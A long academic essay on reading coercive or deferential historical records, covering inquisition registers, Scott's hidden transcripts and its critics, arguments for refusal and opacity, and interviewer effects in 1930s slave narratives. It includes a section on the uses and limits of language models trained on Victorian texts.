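The anthropologist Renato Rosaldo thought that some historians gave too little weight to the power inquisitors held over the people they questioned. In "From the Door of His Tent" (1986), the main work of history he criticized was *Montaillou* (1975), Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie's reconstruction of life in a Pyrenean village. Domanska (2024), in *Revisiting Montaillou*, credits Le Roy Ladurie with making the village's forgotten inhabitants world-famous. Le Roy Ladurie's source was the register of Jacques Fournier, a bishop who interrogated suspected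 heretics in the early fourteenth century and could imprison them or send them to the stake. Rosaldo complained that Le Roy Ladurie acknowledged this coercion in his introduction and then wrote as if Fournier had been a fellow researcher who was skilled at interviewing.

In *Becoming Ethnographic*, Biddick (1994) extended the charge to Ginzburg and others. Such historians claim authority from having been in the archive, and she asked whether they were only taking over the inquisitor's authority.

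Ginzburg had similarly admitted that, although he sympathised with the prisoners, he felt he was looking over the inquisitors' shoulders and hoping, as they did, that the prisoners would talk. His defence was that inquisitors controlled some exchanges more than others, so a historian has to judge each one separately. Because coercion pushes a prisoner towards the expected answer, an unexpected answer is more informative.

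On this test, *Montaillou* contains both strong and weak evidence. When a villager confessed to heresy under Fournier's questioning, the threat could explain the answer. But witnesses also mentioned in passing that women picked lice off their relatives and friends while everyone gossiped. This detail is stronger evidence because nobody's sentence depended on it. Even so, the witnesses' exact words are lost, because Fournier's scribes translated their spoken Occitan into Latin.

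Rosaldo's objection still applies where coercion produced silence, because a villager who protected a friend left no contradiction in the record. Gayatri Spivak raises a different objection. She doubts whether a truer voice exists at all, and better source criticism would not resolve that doubt.

Historians can also find what they hope for. They choose which contradictions to follow, and many sympathise with rebels. Wesche Lira argues that Ginzburg wrote on the side of the persecuted. In Ginzburg's favour, the benandanti, who fought witches to protect the crops, did not fit his initial idea that witchcraft might be a crude form of class struggle.

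One safeguard is for historians to decide in advance what evidence would count against their conclusion. If a historian treats angry petitions as evidence of anger and polite ones as evidence of hidden anger, no petition could show that a tenant was content, although some tenants presumably were.

### When the record contains no answers

Saidiya Hartman's essay "Venus in Two Acts" (2008) is about two African girls who died aboard a British slave ship, the *Recovery*. Its captain, John Kimber, stood trial for murder in 1792 and was acquitted. The surviving record describes the violence against one girl, gives little more than a name, Venus, for the other, and includes no words from either. Hartman wanted to imagine that the girls had been friends and comforted each other, but held back because she suspected the consolation would be for herself and her readers. She used the term "critical fabulation"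 for telling a story from an archive's fragments while making clear that it cannot be verified.

In Guha's and Ginzburg's cases, officials questioned the Santal leaders and inquisitors questioned Menocchio to find out what they thought, whereas slave traders wanted to know how many captives they had and what the captives would sell for. Reading against the grain can therefore recover a good deal about people whom the authorities suspected, but very little about people whose opinions did not interest them. Interviews with former slaves are an important exception, though they came decades after emancipation.

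### Language models trained on old text

A language model can process far more pages than a historian can read, so researchers have begun to try them in historical research. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a small model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, because modern models retain modern assumptions when they imitate Victorians. Most of the 136,302 documents were British publications. Parliamentary and legal documents made up 37 per cent, and essays and letters less than 2 per cent. Masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by about five to one.

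The resulting model reproduces the outlook of the people who wrote and kept such documents. In its internal representation of words, "progress" lies close to "dominion", "conquest" and "empire", while in a modern model used for comparison it lies closer to "improvement" and "machine". Grigorian and Yaghoobian kept these associations so that scholars could study them, and they acknowledge that working-class, colonised and oral traditions are underrepresented.

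TIMECAPSULE is therefore better suited to reading along the grain. It might help a historian see what Casement's colleagues took for granted, but it offers little help in learning what Titu Mir's followers wanted. Parliamentary papers contain some of the words of working people, since commissioners questioned factory hands and child miners. But a historian cannot trace a sentence the model generates to a particular witness, or to the question the witness was answering.

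It is easy to read meaning into the model's mistakes, as it is with a prisoner's odd answers. Prompted with the word "computer", TIMECAPSULE produced a passage about an enlarged lung full of pus. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trace a path from calculation through vital statistics to disease, and treat the passage as a clue to how Victorians connected ideas. But medical texts make up 7 per cent of the corpus, and a small model may simply have drifted into medical writing. Menocchio's judges could ask him to explain the cheese, but asking the model about the lung would only produce more text in the same style.

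*From Archives to Algorithms* (Skarpelis, 2026) uses Ginzburg's work to put this in general terms. Inquisition records are distorted, but they refer to real people and events, so a contradiction in them may be a trace of what a prisoner believed. An oddity in generated text points instead to the training data, the limits of the model or a failure in how developers optimised it. Skarpelis thinks that historians' suspicion of tidy documents and interest in anomalies are still useful for studying how text-generating systems work.

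Skarpelis is more critical of models that simulate dead people. Khan Academy, an educational organisation, offered students a chatbot that played Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and led others to freedom. Critics objected that it modernised her language and sensibility. Tubman could not write, so other people had already recorded her words for her, and the chatbot added another layer of mediation. Skarpelis thinks simulations like this overwrite a missing archive.

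*Critical Confabulation*, the 2025 paper that used a collection of Black writing and testimony, takes a more cautious approach. It adapts Hartman's idea by having models propose a missing event in a person's life that fits the surrounding documents. These proposals may suggest where to look next. But the hidden transcript consists largely of the kinds of events that people did not usually record, and a model that fills gaps with likely events will tend to miss them because it favors the kinds that were usually recorded.

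Generated text could also make ordinary source criticism harder. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two scholars a mixture of real and generated passages. In 45 per cent of their judgments on the real passages, the scholars said a machine had written them. One scholar accepted a generated passage about a country parish because it was "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian."

Language models may be more useful for searching archives than for speaking on behalf of the people recorded in them. A historian could use one to search thousands of transcripts for exchanges in which the answer does not fit the question, then read those pages in the original. Ginzburg had to rely on luck to find the benandanti. But a model trained mainly on inquisitors' prose might mistake an unfamiliar word for a copying error, so it would be sensible to test it first on the Friuli trials, where historians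 already know what it should find.

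## The view that no truer voice lies behind the deference

A historian who learns what tenants said about their landlord in his absence still has to decide how much of it they meant. Scott's critics have given three reasons for doubt. The tenants may have meant the respectful things they said to the landlord's face. Their grumbling may also have been a performance, put on for the neighbours. And some people may be in a position where nobody takes their words as they intend them, however carefully a later reader searches. Critics often conflate these arguments, but each undermines a different claim, and one can accept any of them without the others.

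### Whether people mean their deference

Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926, wanted to know why workers in western Europe had not followed the Russians into revolution. Part of his answer was hegemony. Ruling classes have police and armies, but they also win consent, because schools, churches and newspapers spread a view of the world that makes their leadership seem like common sense. Gramsci did not think this consent was complete. In his prison notebooks he described a worker with two outlooks, one implicit in what he did alongside other workers and one he had inherited and repeated without examining it.

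The British theorist Steven Lukes made a related claim in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). A landlord has power over a tenant if he wins their quarrels or can keep a quarrel from coming up. Lukes thought the landlord would have even more power if he could shape what the tenant wanted, so that the tenant never felt a grievance. John Gaventa applied this idea to a coal-mining valley in Appalachia in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). A British-owned company controlled most of the land, and residents seldom protested. Gaventa argued that repeated defeats had taught them that protest was useless, and that in time many stopped considering it.

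Silence looks the same whether people are content, frightened or resigned, so Gaventa studied what people did when the company's hold weakened. If people complain as soon as it is safe, they probably had those complaints all along. But people may also start to want things once they see a chance of getting them.

Wants that shrink to fit the available options are called adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen thought the widows had come to regard poor health as normal. The survey can't rule out the simpler explanation that they knew they were ill and saw no point in complaining to a stranger with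 a questionnaire.

Marxists have long used the term "false consciousness" for cases like these. McCoy calls it a diagnostic concept because it identifies people's political beliefs and desires as defective on the grounds that they conflict with their interests. Anyone who makes the diagnosis therefore has to know those interests without relying on what the people themselves say.

### Scott's answer: thick and thin

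Scott began his reply by distinguishing a thick version of false consciousness, in which subordinates believe that the order that keeps them at the bottom is just, from a thin version, in which they believe only that it is inevitable. He thought the thick version was generally untenable and the thin one plausible but still wrong. *Discourse in Action*, Vazquez's paper on the 1995 Million Man March in Washington, summarises Scott's objection that proponents of both versions read too much into the absence of open hostility, which fear of punishment would explain.

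Scott's main point was that deferential behaviour is poor evidence of what subordinates believe. They act deferential because it is safer, and their superiors encourage the act because it flatters them. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* explains that this produces a steady supply of behaviour that looks like hegemony whether or not anybody believes in it. Tassadiq, in *From the Archives*, describes a modern case from Nicolas Martin's research in rural Punjab, in Pakistan. Peasants there are the majority, but many are in debt bondage, and landlords have a near monopoly on violence and can buy votes with small cash payments. The election returns would show peasants supporting landlords, and these conditions would explain why without a theory of ideology.

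Scott challenged the thick version with evidence that low-caste Indians were much less likely than Brahmins to accept karma as the explanation of their position, and tended to blame poverty or an ancient injustice instead. Abercrombie and Turner (1978), in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis*, also cited evidence that subordinate classes do not share the beliefs of the class above them. Sidanius and Pratto (2012), in *Let's Both Agree That You're Really Stupid*, argue that control over ideas suits dominant groups much better than force does. That explains why these groups try to control ideas, but it is not evidence that they succeed.

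Scott answered the thin version by pointing out that people with no experience of another social order can still imagine one. European peasants enjoyed prints of a world turned upside down, in which the ox slaughtered the butcher. Religious movements promised an age without lords or taxes. Peasants also rebelled when they had very little chance of winning, which would be odd if they thought nothing could change.

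Scott granted that people might accept or even endorse their subordination under either of two conditions. The first is that many of them can expect to hold the same power over others later, as when young men obey elders and eventually become elders. The second is that their superiors watch them closely and keep them so isolated that they cannot talk among themselves, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps.

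The second condition is rare, but the first is common in ordinary life. A young wife who takes orders from her mother-in-law may one day give them to a daughter-in-law, and junior employees hope for promotion. Scott's argument is strongest for slaves and untouchables, who could expect no such change, and weaker for the insecure workers whose emails and posts are now in training data.

The theorist Timothy Mitchell objected to the answer on different grounds. A comment on *Analyzing peasant consciousness* recalls his argument that when peasants resist only in small ways because they think exploitation is inevitable, their behavior is an example of hegemony. The dispute is partly about what "hegemony" means. Scott would agree that the poor of Sedaka were not trying to abolish landlords. But a tenant can consider rent unavoidable and still resent paying it, and that resentment matters to anyone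 studying his values.

There is better evidence that some deference is sincere. Brian Fegan, who studied tenant farmers in Central Luzon in the Philippines, was constantly baffled by the contradictory ways they talked about their landlords. Ortner (1995), in *Resistance and the Problem of Ethnographic Refusal*, quotes his report that many men, while privately describing how they got by, broke off to say they found stealing from the landlord distasteful. They also disliked working as his guards, "but what else could a person with children do?" These men had little reason to flatter an absent landlord, though they may have wanted Fegan to think well of them. Ortner adds that the powerful often have something to offer, so people can have real reasons for mixed feelings.

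Deference may sometimes be sincere, which weakens the claim that subordinates always see through their rulers. The claim that the written record is misleading is much less affected, because sincere and insincere petitions read alike.

### Whether offstage talk is also a performance

Scott compared life under domination to the theatre, with a stage where people wear masks and a backstage where they take them off. The linguistic anthropologist Susan Gal objected to his idea of the backstage in "Language and the 'Arts of Resistance'" (1995). *Not quite seeing like James C. Scott*, a post written after Scott's death in 2024, summarises her case and quotes her description of his use of the metaphor as "shallow". People backstage also choose their words to suit their listeners, and express anger or grief in forms they have learned from others. Gal thought Scott had assumed a natural self, with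 natural emotions, that speaks plainly once the danger has passed.

She also objected to the word "transcript". Powerful people usually commission transcripts, and whoever makes one decides which speech to write down and which to leave out. People in the slave quarters have conversations whose meaning depends on tone, on who is present and on what happened that morning, but the word suggests a finished text that only needs finding.

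Lila Abu-Lughod's *Veiled Sentiments* (1986) is a study of Awlad 'Ali Bedouin in Egypt's Western Desert. In ordinary conversation, people who had lost a spouse or a lover often professed anger or indifference, as the Bedouin code of honour required. Among intimates, the same people recited short poems about longing and despair. These poems were also traditional and highly formulaic, and people admired those who recited them well. Abu-Lughod concluded that both ways of speaking belonged to Bedouin culture and that neither was more authentic.

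Gal is right to criticize the inference from "private" to "sincere". Scott often made it, even though his own definition allows offstage talk to confirm what people do in public. Her criticism does not undermine his observation that people talk differently when the landlord leaves. Her argument depends on that observation, since she holds that audiences shape speech.

### Whose hidden transcript it is

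Offstage audiences have hierarchies of their own. In "The Romance of Resistance" (1990), Abu-Lughod warned scholars against celebrating every act of defiance as proof of an unconquered spirit. She suggested studying defiance to learn what kinds of power people live under. For example, young Bedouin women defied their elders by buying lingerie and cosmetics, but this made them more dependent on their husbands, who paid for the goods.

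Ortner made the same complaint about histories of resistance that leave out conflicts within subordinate groups, between men and women, parents and children, or chiefs and commoners. One of her examples is a history of the Maya under Spanish conquest, which she otherwise admired. It describes war captives who worked the chiefs' land and female slaves who served in their households, but balances each of these facts with something the chiefs gave in return. The historian even wondered whether the Maya regarded war as a burden, and Ortner replied that the captives whom the victors killed or enslaved presumably did.

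A woman who complains about the men of her own group risks being accused of helping its enemies. British officials in India cited the burning of widows to justify colonial rule, so Indian women had reason to be careful. So when a group's offstage talk sounds united against its rulers, that may partly reflect who felt free to speak. The wife of one of Scott's tenant farmers might have had a hidden transcript about her husband that neither the landlord nor the other tenants ever heard.

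Ortner also thought that studies of resistance described culture too thinly. During Scott's fieldwork in Kedah, rumours of religious prophecies circulated, along with a "flying letter" that contained similar ones. Scott gave religious movements a few pages near the end of *Weapons of the Weak* and printed the letter in an appendix without analysing it. A study of what the poor say about the rich may miss much of what they care about when they are not thinking about the rich.

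### Official language without belief

The argument so far has assumed that people either believe the official story or privately reject it. Two studies of authoritarian states suggest that these are not the only possibilities.

In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), Lisa Wedeen described the cult of Hafiz al-Asad, who ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000. Official publications called him the country's premier pharmacist. Hardly anyone believed this, and the regime did not need them to. Wedeen argued that the regime benefited from the absurdity, because people who repeat an obvious falsehood on demand show one another that they will obey. She told of an officer who ordered soldiers to recount their dreams. The first few described Asad's face lighting up the sky. Then a soldier she called M offered an obscene dream about the officer's bedroom, for which he was beaten and discharged.

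Wedeen's evidence supports Scott on disbelief but suggests that it mattered less politically than he thought. Syrians told jokes about Asad, and everyone knew that everyone else was pretending, yet the regime lasted. A researcher who discovered the jokes would have learned that Syrians did not believe the claim that Asad was a pharmacist, but this was already widely known. Learning what they wanted in his place would have taken much more work.

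Alexei Yurchak went further in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006), a study of the Soviet Union from the 1950s to the 1980s. After Stalin's death, nobody had the authority to rule on correct wording, so officials copied earlier texts to be safe. As their language became more rigid, its literal meaning mattered less. At meetings of the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, members raised their hands for resolutions they had barely listened to. Voting marked them as normal members of Soviet society and left them free to pursue other interests, including rock music. Many of them sincerely valued education, equality and friendship, which they saw as socialist values. They tended to find dissidents and zealous activists equally tiresome.

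If Yurchak is right, it would be a mistake to read the minutes of a unanimous Komsomol vote as a sign of loyalty to the resolution, or to look for secret opposition behind the vote. However, many of his witnesses were educated people from large cities who had been young in the last Soviet decades, and many spoke to him after the system had collapsed. A collective farmer in the 1950s had more to fear and might well have had a hidden transcript of the kind Scott described.

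*Not quite seeing like James C. Scott* discusses present-day Russia, where silence about the war in Ukraine allows observers to count people as supporters. It also notes that Russians who oppose the war often agree with Putin that ordinary Russians all think alike, though they attribute this to brainwashing. Their private dissent thus includes part of the official view, and sorting their remarks into "public" and "hidden" would not separate one from the other.

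### Spivak and the problem of being heard

Gayatri Spivak's essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?" (1988) is mostly about what happens after someone has spoken. She distinguished two meanings of "represent": to speak for somebody, as a member of parliament does, and to portray somebody, as a painter does. She argued that intellectuals who claim only to let the oppressed speak for themselves usually do both without admitting it. In the colonial debate over widow burning, British officials said they were saving the women, and some Indian men answered that the women wanted to die. Spivak found that the women's own testimony was missing from the debate.

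Spivak's main case is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a teenager who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. People usually attributed such deaths to illicit pregnancy, but Bhaduri was menstruating, which ruled this out. Nearly ten years later it emerged that she had belonged to a group fighting for Indian independence. The group had entrusted her with a political assassination, and she could neither carry it out nor bear to betray its trust. Spivak argued that Bhaduri had waited for her period to begin because she knew people would otherwise assume she was pregnant. When Spivak asked about her decades later, Bhaduri's nieces said it seemed to have been a case of illicit love.

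Bhaduri had gone to terrible lengths to prevent that reading, but her own family arrived at it anyway. Spivak concluded that the subaltern cannot speak. Subaltern people do express themselves, but in Spivak's sense speaking also requires a listener who can understand their words or acts as they meant them. Bhaduri had no such listener because none of the available stories about young women fit what she meant.

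Bhaduri's case does not support so strong a conclusion. Spivak did work out what Bhaduri had probably meant, using family connections and the physical evidence, so the message was difficult but not impossible to understand. Spivak also later acknowledged that Bhaduri was middle-class, and called her own statement that the subaltern cannot speak "inadvisable". The case does show that a record can survive, and even reach sympathetic people, without being understood. Finding more documents may therefore not be enough, and reading against the grain, as Guha practised it, still relies in part on the assumption that it will be.

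Ortner thought some of Spivak's followers had made the problem worse. Her example is an article by Zakia Pathak and Rajeswari Sunder Rajan about Shahbano, a divorced Muslim woman in India who sued her former husband for support. The court's award conflicted with local Islamic divorce law and caused a national controversy. Shahbano then rejected the award in an open letter, declaring solidarity with other Muslims. Pathak and Rajan interpreted her reversal as a refusal to be the helpless woman the court was protecting. Ortner suspected that relatives and neighbours had pushed her into giving up money she badly needed and had sought for ten years.

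Neither reading is certain. But Shahbano had given two press interviews, one on national television, and the article did not discuss them, on the ground that interviews should have no special authority as a guide to her mind. Reasonable doubt about whether an interview reveals somebody's inner self does not seem a good reason to leave out what she said, particularly in an article about how hard it is for women like her to be heard.

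### What offstage talk can show about values

If a hidden transcript is also speech before an audience, it is most reliable as evidence of what that audience would accept. The nickname "Kadir Ceti" worked in Sedaka because everyone who used it understood that lending at interest was shameful. A man might have used it to amuse his friends while privately admiring Kadir's business sense. It would still be evidence of what his friends condemned, and so of the village's values, though not necessarily of his own.

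Remarks that go against the views of those present, such as praise for the master in the slave quarters, are better evidence of what an individual believes. Conduct is useful evidence too, especially when it requires a sacrifice and few people will hear of it.

Talk can also change the values that a researcher hopes to find. Feminist groups made consciousness raising, in which people compare their experiences, well known around 1970. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that it can, under certain conditions, give people a justified criticism of their situation. A woman might arrive at a meeting thinking she was bad at managing the housework and go home thinking her husband should do half of it. Both opinions would be sincere, but a researcher who recorded only the first ten minutes would describe her values differently from one who recorded only the last ten.

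This limits what a better archive or corpus could provide. In the invented village, 59 per cent of the tenants' remarks about their landlord were critical, but that figure does not measure what the tenants thought of him. A model trained on all of those remarks would still have to infer their opinion from what they said to each audience and from anything it had learned about what they did.

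## The view that hidden transcripts should stay hidden

Some scholars think outsiders should not try to build a fuller record of what subordinate groups say in private. They accept that such a record might correct mistakes, but they argue that people hid this talk to protect themselves and that writing it down may remove that protection. Scott's later books supplied part of the argument, although he had published what the poor of Sedaka said about their landlord.

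### Surnames and legibility

*Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about legibility, the degree to which an outside authority can see, record and act on people and their practices. A place can be clear to its residents and still baffle an official. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott's short restatement of the book, gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so the state calls this one Route 77.

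Surnames have a similar history. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent ones. Neighbours told one John from another by his trade, his father's name or some peculiarity, and the label usually died with him. Such labels were little use to a tax collector from outside. In 1427 Florence tried to register the names, ages, land and wealth of everyone it ruled. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, but only a fifth did in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, where officials seldom went. Tuscans understood what the register was for, and Scott attributes its failure largely to their foot-dragging.

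Officials design such records for their own purposes and leave out whatever doesn't serve them. The records can then change the people they describe. Western states later made a permanent surname a condition of citizenship, so families took on the fixed names that officials needed for their registers. France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside, so peasants built houses with as few openings as possible. Scott thought the damage to rural health lasted over a century.

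Scott did not think legibility was always bad. A driver injured on Route 77 wants the ambulance crew to know which road that is. But a government needs much the same kind of information to pay disability benefits as to watch its enemies, and the people on its lists can't control how it uses them. Scott added that large companies simplify as drastically as states, but that their simplifications must be profitable.

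A collection of hidden talk would reveal what people had worked hardest to keep out of official records. For example, the tithe office in Kedah could have made good use of a full account of how farmers under-declared their land.

### Peoples who may have avoided writing

In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argued that the ancestors of many hill peoples in mainland Southeast Asia had fled taxes, conscription and forced labour in the valley kingdoms, and had adopted ways of life that made them hard to rule, such as moving their fields and doing without chiefs. In chapter 6½ he suggested, with some hesitation, that living without writing might be another such way of life. A group with no written genealogy can revise its account of its ancestry when its alliances change. The website Artefacts of Writing (2017) quotes his claim that the absence of texts gives people "freedom of maneuver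 in history, genealogy, and legibility".

Kelly argues in *The art of not being legible* that the hill peoples' own stories count against this view. Many of the stories are about how their ancestors lost writing. In the Akha story, people fleeing an army ate the buffalo skins they had written on, and in one Hmong version horses ate the script. People tell these stories with regret. In the 1820s Karen villagers told a missionary that since losing their book they had been "a nation of slaves".

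Hill peoples also kept trying to get writing back. Kelly counts nine scripts they invented from the 1840s onwards, nearly all under charismatic leaders and during violent conflict with lowland states. In 1962 a teacher named Htae Bu Phae devised an alphabet for the Karen languages in a single night to show that his people were distinct from the Burmese. A separatist party later adopted it, and some people call it "rebel literacy".

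Kelly accepts a narrower version of Scott's claim. Unlike the lowland states, the leaders rarely used their scripts for accounts or administration. They used them for scriptures, ritual objects and political movements, and their opponents could not read the scripts. These groups apparently wanted to keep written records and control who could read them. That is a better argument for keeping some talk hidden than the claim that they rejected writing altogether.

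### Opacity and refusal

The Martinican poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant made a more general case. Critical Legal Thinking's *Édouard Glissant* (2023) traces his demand for a "right to opacity" to 1981. In *For Opacity*, a chapter of *Poetics of Relation* (1990), he argued that Western thinkers usually understand a person by measuring him against a scale they already have. Even a tolerant observer, who ranks nobody, relates other people to his own norm. Glissant pointed out that "grasp", which can mean "understand", also describes hands that seize things and pull them in. He thought people could like one another, work together and feel solidarity without this kind of understanding. He claimed the right to opacity for everyone, and did not equate opacity with isolation.

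The writer Arturo Desimone asks what offshore bankers in the Caribbean would make of such a right. In *R-Words* (2014), Tuck and Yang distinguish people from power, and they think power deserves scrutiny. This distinction answers the question about the bankers but is harder to apply to a tenant farmer who fears his landlord and bullies his wife.

*The Politics of Édouard Glissant's Right to Opacity* (2019) argues that opacity is a protection people have to achieve politically rather than one they already possess. In *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007), the anthropologist Audra Simpson gives an example of what this can involve, drawn from her research on who counts as a member of Kahnawake, the Mohawk reserve in southern Quebec to which she belongs.

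The question was painful because of an earlier official record. Mohawks traced descent through the mother's clan, but Canada's Indian Act traced it through the father. A woman who married a white man lost her legal status as an Indian, and so did her children, while a white woman who married an Indian man gained it. By the time Canada reinstated the women in the 1980s, people in Kahnawake had lived under these rules for about a century and had partly absorbed them. The reserve's elected government drew up its own membership code requiring 50 per cent Indian ancestry, and practically everyone both attacked and defended it.

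Simpson interviewed a man who had lived in Kahnawake all his life but was not on the membership list. He kept telling her that "no one seems to know" about the rules. Simpson knew his situation, and knew that everyone else did too. She took him to mean that they should drop the subject, so she did, and she told her readers she would not explain further. Other people asked her to turn off the recorder. She also held back material that might not have harmed anyone but would have weakened the community's hard-won control over how others portrayed it. One of her tests for publishing something was whether she could still go home afterward.

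The man also said in the interview that his mother avoided the subject, that people gave him vague answers when he asked, and that he was curious to know more. He may have been politely declining to talk, as Simpson thought, or others may have been keeping the story from him.

Tuck and Yang apply refusal to social research in general. They complain that universities invite subordinate people to speak but mostly want to hear about their pain. Yang, who had taught writing to Southeast Asian refugees, learned from them that well-meaning teachers repeatedly asked for stories about refugees as victims and regarded these as the students' authentic voice. If this is common, collecting more private talk could replace a record full of deference with one full of suffering, and neither would be a fair sample of what people say.

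They say they are not arguing for silence. They think people should pass stories on, especially to those they love, but need not give all of them to social scientists. Refusal can also redirect attention. The artist Ken Gonzales-Day removed the victim and the rope from old photographs of lynchings, leaving the crowd that had come to watch.

Tuck and Yang warn against applying these ideas outside their original setting. Simpson's refusal depends partly on the Mohawks' claim to be a sovereign nation. A warehouse worker who complains to her friends about a manager has no nation to refuse on her behalf, so leaving her words alone needs a more ordinary justification.

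### Four arguments and what each would forbid

Defenders of refusal tend to conflate four arguments, which concern punishment, meaning, consent and the places where people talk freely. These arguments lead to different rules.

Records can get people punished. Changing the names protects the speakers better than it protects their practices. A description of tithe evasion in Sedaka could help a collector anywhere in Kedah, even though the village's name is false. This argument against recording applies to anything the authorities might obtain, including a villager's own diary, but only while there are still people who could be punished.

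Words can also lose their meaning outside their setting. Tuck and Yang write that some stories "die a little" inside social science, because part of their meaning lies in what the teller leaves unsaid. "No one seems to know" looks like ignorance to a reader who has never been to Kahnawake. This argument is no reason to stop members from keeping records, and a careful scholar can describe the setting. It is strongest against model training, since text in a corpus often doesn't record who was listening. But petitions lose their setting too, and few people would keep them out of archives. The argument is usually a reason to add context, except where explaining a remark would spoil it.

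Consent depends on who agreed and to what. Members of the Havasupai tribe in the Grand Canyon gave blood for diabetes research, and a university researcher also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Tuck and Yang object that relying on a signed form treats shared knowledge as one person's property. The Manifest-No, a feminist statement about data, similarly favours community control of information. But communities can silence their own members. When Indian women campaigned to recover their status, their band councils opposed them, and they won only after going to the United Nations. If the councils could have vetoed what their members put on record, they might have stopped them.

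The argument about protected places follows from Scott's account of what people need to talk freely. If tenants learn that somebody is recording their conversations, they may start to talk as they would in front of the landlord, even if the recorder is a friend, everyone has agreed and nobody has suffered. Because the loss falls on people who have not yet spoken, the argument rules out recording by members as well as outsiders in any setting that people still use, but allows memoirs about a setting they have left. How much damage one listener does is an empirical question, and Scott's note-taking did not stop people in Sedaka from confiding in him.

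| Argument | Recording by members | Recording by outsiders | Publication | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Only if the authorities can't get the record | Only if the authorities can't get the record | Only once the danger has passed | Only once the danger has passed |
| Loss of meaning | Yes | Yes, with notes on the setting | Yes, unless explanation would spoil it | Rarely |
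| Consent | If those present agree | If the speakers, and perhaps the group, agree | With separate permission | With separate permission |
| Protected places | Only after people have stopped using the place | Only after people have stopped using the place | If it exposes no place still in use | If it exposes no place still in use |

None of these arguments rules out all recording permanently. Historians can publish a medieval serf's joke about his lord without endangering the serf or the place where he told it. But they can't ask his permission, and they may not understand the joke.

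### Governed by other people's accounts

The strongest objection in principle is that a group with no record of its own is governed according to what others write about it. Simpson herself gives the example of Captain Cook's account of Australia, which described its people as too uncivilised to have any form of land tenure. Their territory could therefore be taken under the doctrine of *terra nullius*, or empty land, which stood until the High Court's *Mabo* decision in 1992.

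In *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott, the economist Brad DeLong makes the related argument that a state that can't see a tenant can't protect him from his landlord's thugs. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that landlords were hiring away his soldiers for private business. Flavius Apion was one of the great landlords of the time. His tenant Anoup wrote to him for mercy after his cattle died and he fell into debt, calling himself a "wretched slave" though he was legally free. DeLong admits that we don't know what Anoup thought. Better records might not have saved Anoup, since Apion had also run part of Justinian's administration.

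Refusal also makes the surviving record more deferential. If the tenants of the invented village withdrew the seven surviving remarks they had made among themselves, the share of the record that is critical would fall from about 17 per cent to 10 per cent.

Defenders of refusal can reply that knowing people doesn't require recording them. Tuck and Yang write of the stories they hold back, "It is enough that we know them." Someone who lives among people can know them well without writing anything down. Even a government often doesn't need to know what people say in private. To protect Anoup, Justinian needed to know the terms of his tenancy and how many armed men Apion employed, but not what tenants said about Apion at night. In the *Mabo* case, Torres Strait Islanders chose to tell a court how they held their land. An Allegra Lab review of Simpson's later book defends the stories she left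 unfinished and advises readers to learn from Indigenous people who decide to speak.

The reply is much weaker for anyone who can't visit or ask. A historian a century later has only records of the tenants, and so does a language model. A record of the refusal itself would help such readers. Simpson printed the man's evasive answers and said that she was leaving something out, so her readers know that her account is incomplete. A file of respectful letters to a landlord usually contains no such warning.

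## How former slaves' testimony changed with the interviewer

The arguments so far mostly assume that people speak differently to listeners who have power over them. This is hard to check because it requires records of similar people discussing the same subject with listeners of different standing. Interviews with former slaves in the United States come closer than most sources. In the 1930s the federal government employed both white and Black interviewers to ask elderly people about slavery, and many transcripts include the interviewer's name. A reader can therefore look for an interviewer effect, a difference in answers caused by who asks the question.

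When a researcher visited Martin Jackson, who was ninety and blind, in San Antonio, Jackson wanted to know who the caller was, who had directed the visit, and which branch of the government was interested in slavery before he would talk. He then explained that many former slaves "closes the door before they tell the truth" about slavery. When the door was open, they talked about how kind their masters were. Jackson did not blame them, since they had learned early to be careful about saying anything uncomplimentary. He said his own owners had treated him well, but he had still spent most of his time thinking about running away.

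*I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin* (Kambhampati, 2018), a Yale statistics thesis, places Jackson in Virginia, but he was a Texan. The Texas volume of the interviews, available on Project Gutenberg, gives his birthplace as Victoria County, Texas. The thesis's title does quote a Virginia interview, in which the Reverend Israel Massie explained that he was scared of making enemies.

### The Federal Writers' Project

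The Federal Writers' Project gave work to unemployed writers during the Great Depression. Between 1936 and 1938 its staff interviewed about 2,300 former slaves. White people conducted roughly 1,900 of the interviews.

Nobody knows how the interviewers chose whom to visit. According to the Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, they reached less than 2 per cent of the former slaves still alive. Most of these lived in cities, although most Black people of that age lived in the country. Emancipation had come more than seventy years earlier, and most of those interviewed had known slavery only as children or adolescents.

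The former slaves were also poor, and they lived under Jim Crow, the laws and customs by which white Southerners enforced segregation, often with violence. Some of the white interviewers came from families that had owned slaves, in a few cases the same family that had owned the person being interviewed. Interviewers did not always explain why they had come. Some people took them for officials who might arrange a pension or relief, and so had a reason to be agreeable.

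In *Long Past Slavery* (2016), the historian Catherine Stewart studied how the project worked. Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016) recounts that she found several interviewers who belonged to the United Daughters of the Confederacy, and that their reports featured slaves who had loved their masters too much to want freedom. Florida, Louisiana and Virginia briefly had segregated Negro Writers' Units, whose members included the novelist and anthropologist Zora Neale Hurston. Former slaves told Black interviewers more about cruelty, resistance and their joy when slavery ended.

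Editors then changed the interviews. In 1937 John Lomax, the project's national folklore editor, steered the staff towards gossip, folk customs and small incidents of farm life. The historian George Rawick compared early versions of the Texas interviews with the versions the state office sent to Washington. Most of the material missing from the later versions went against white ideas of proper race relations.

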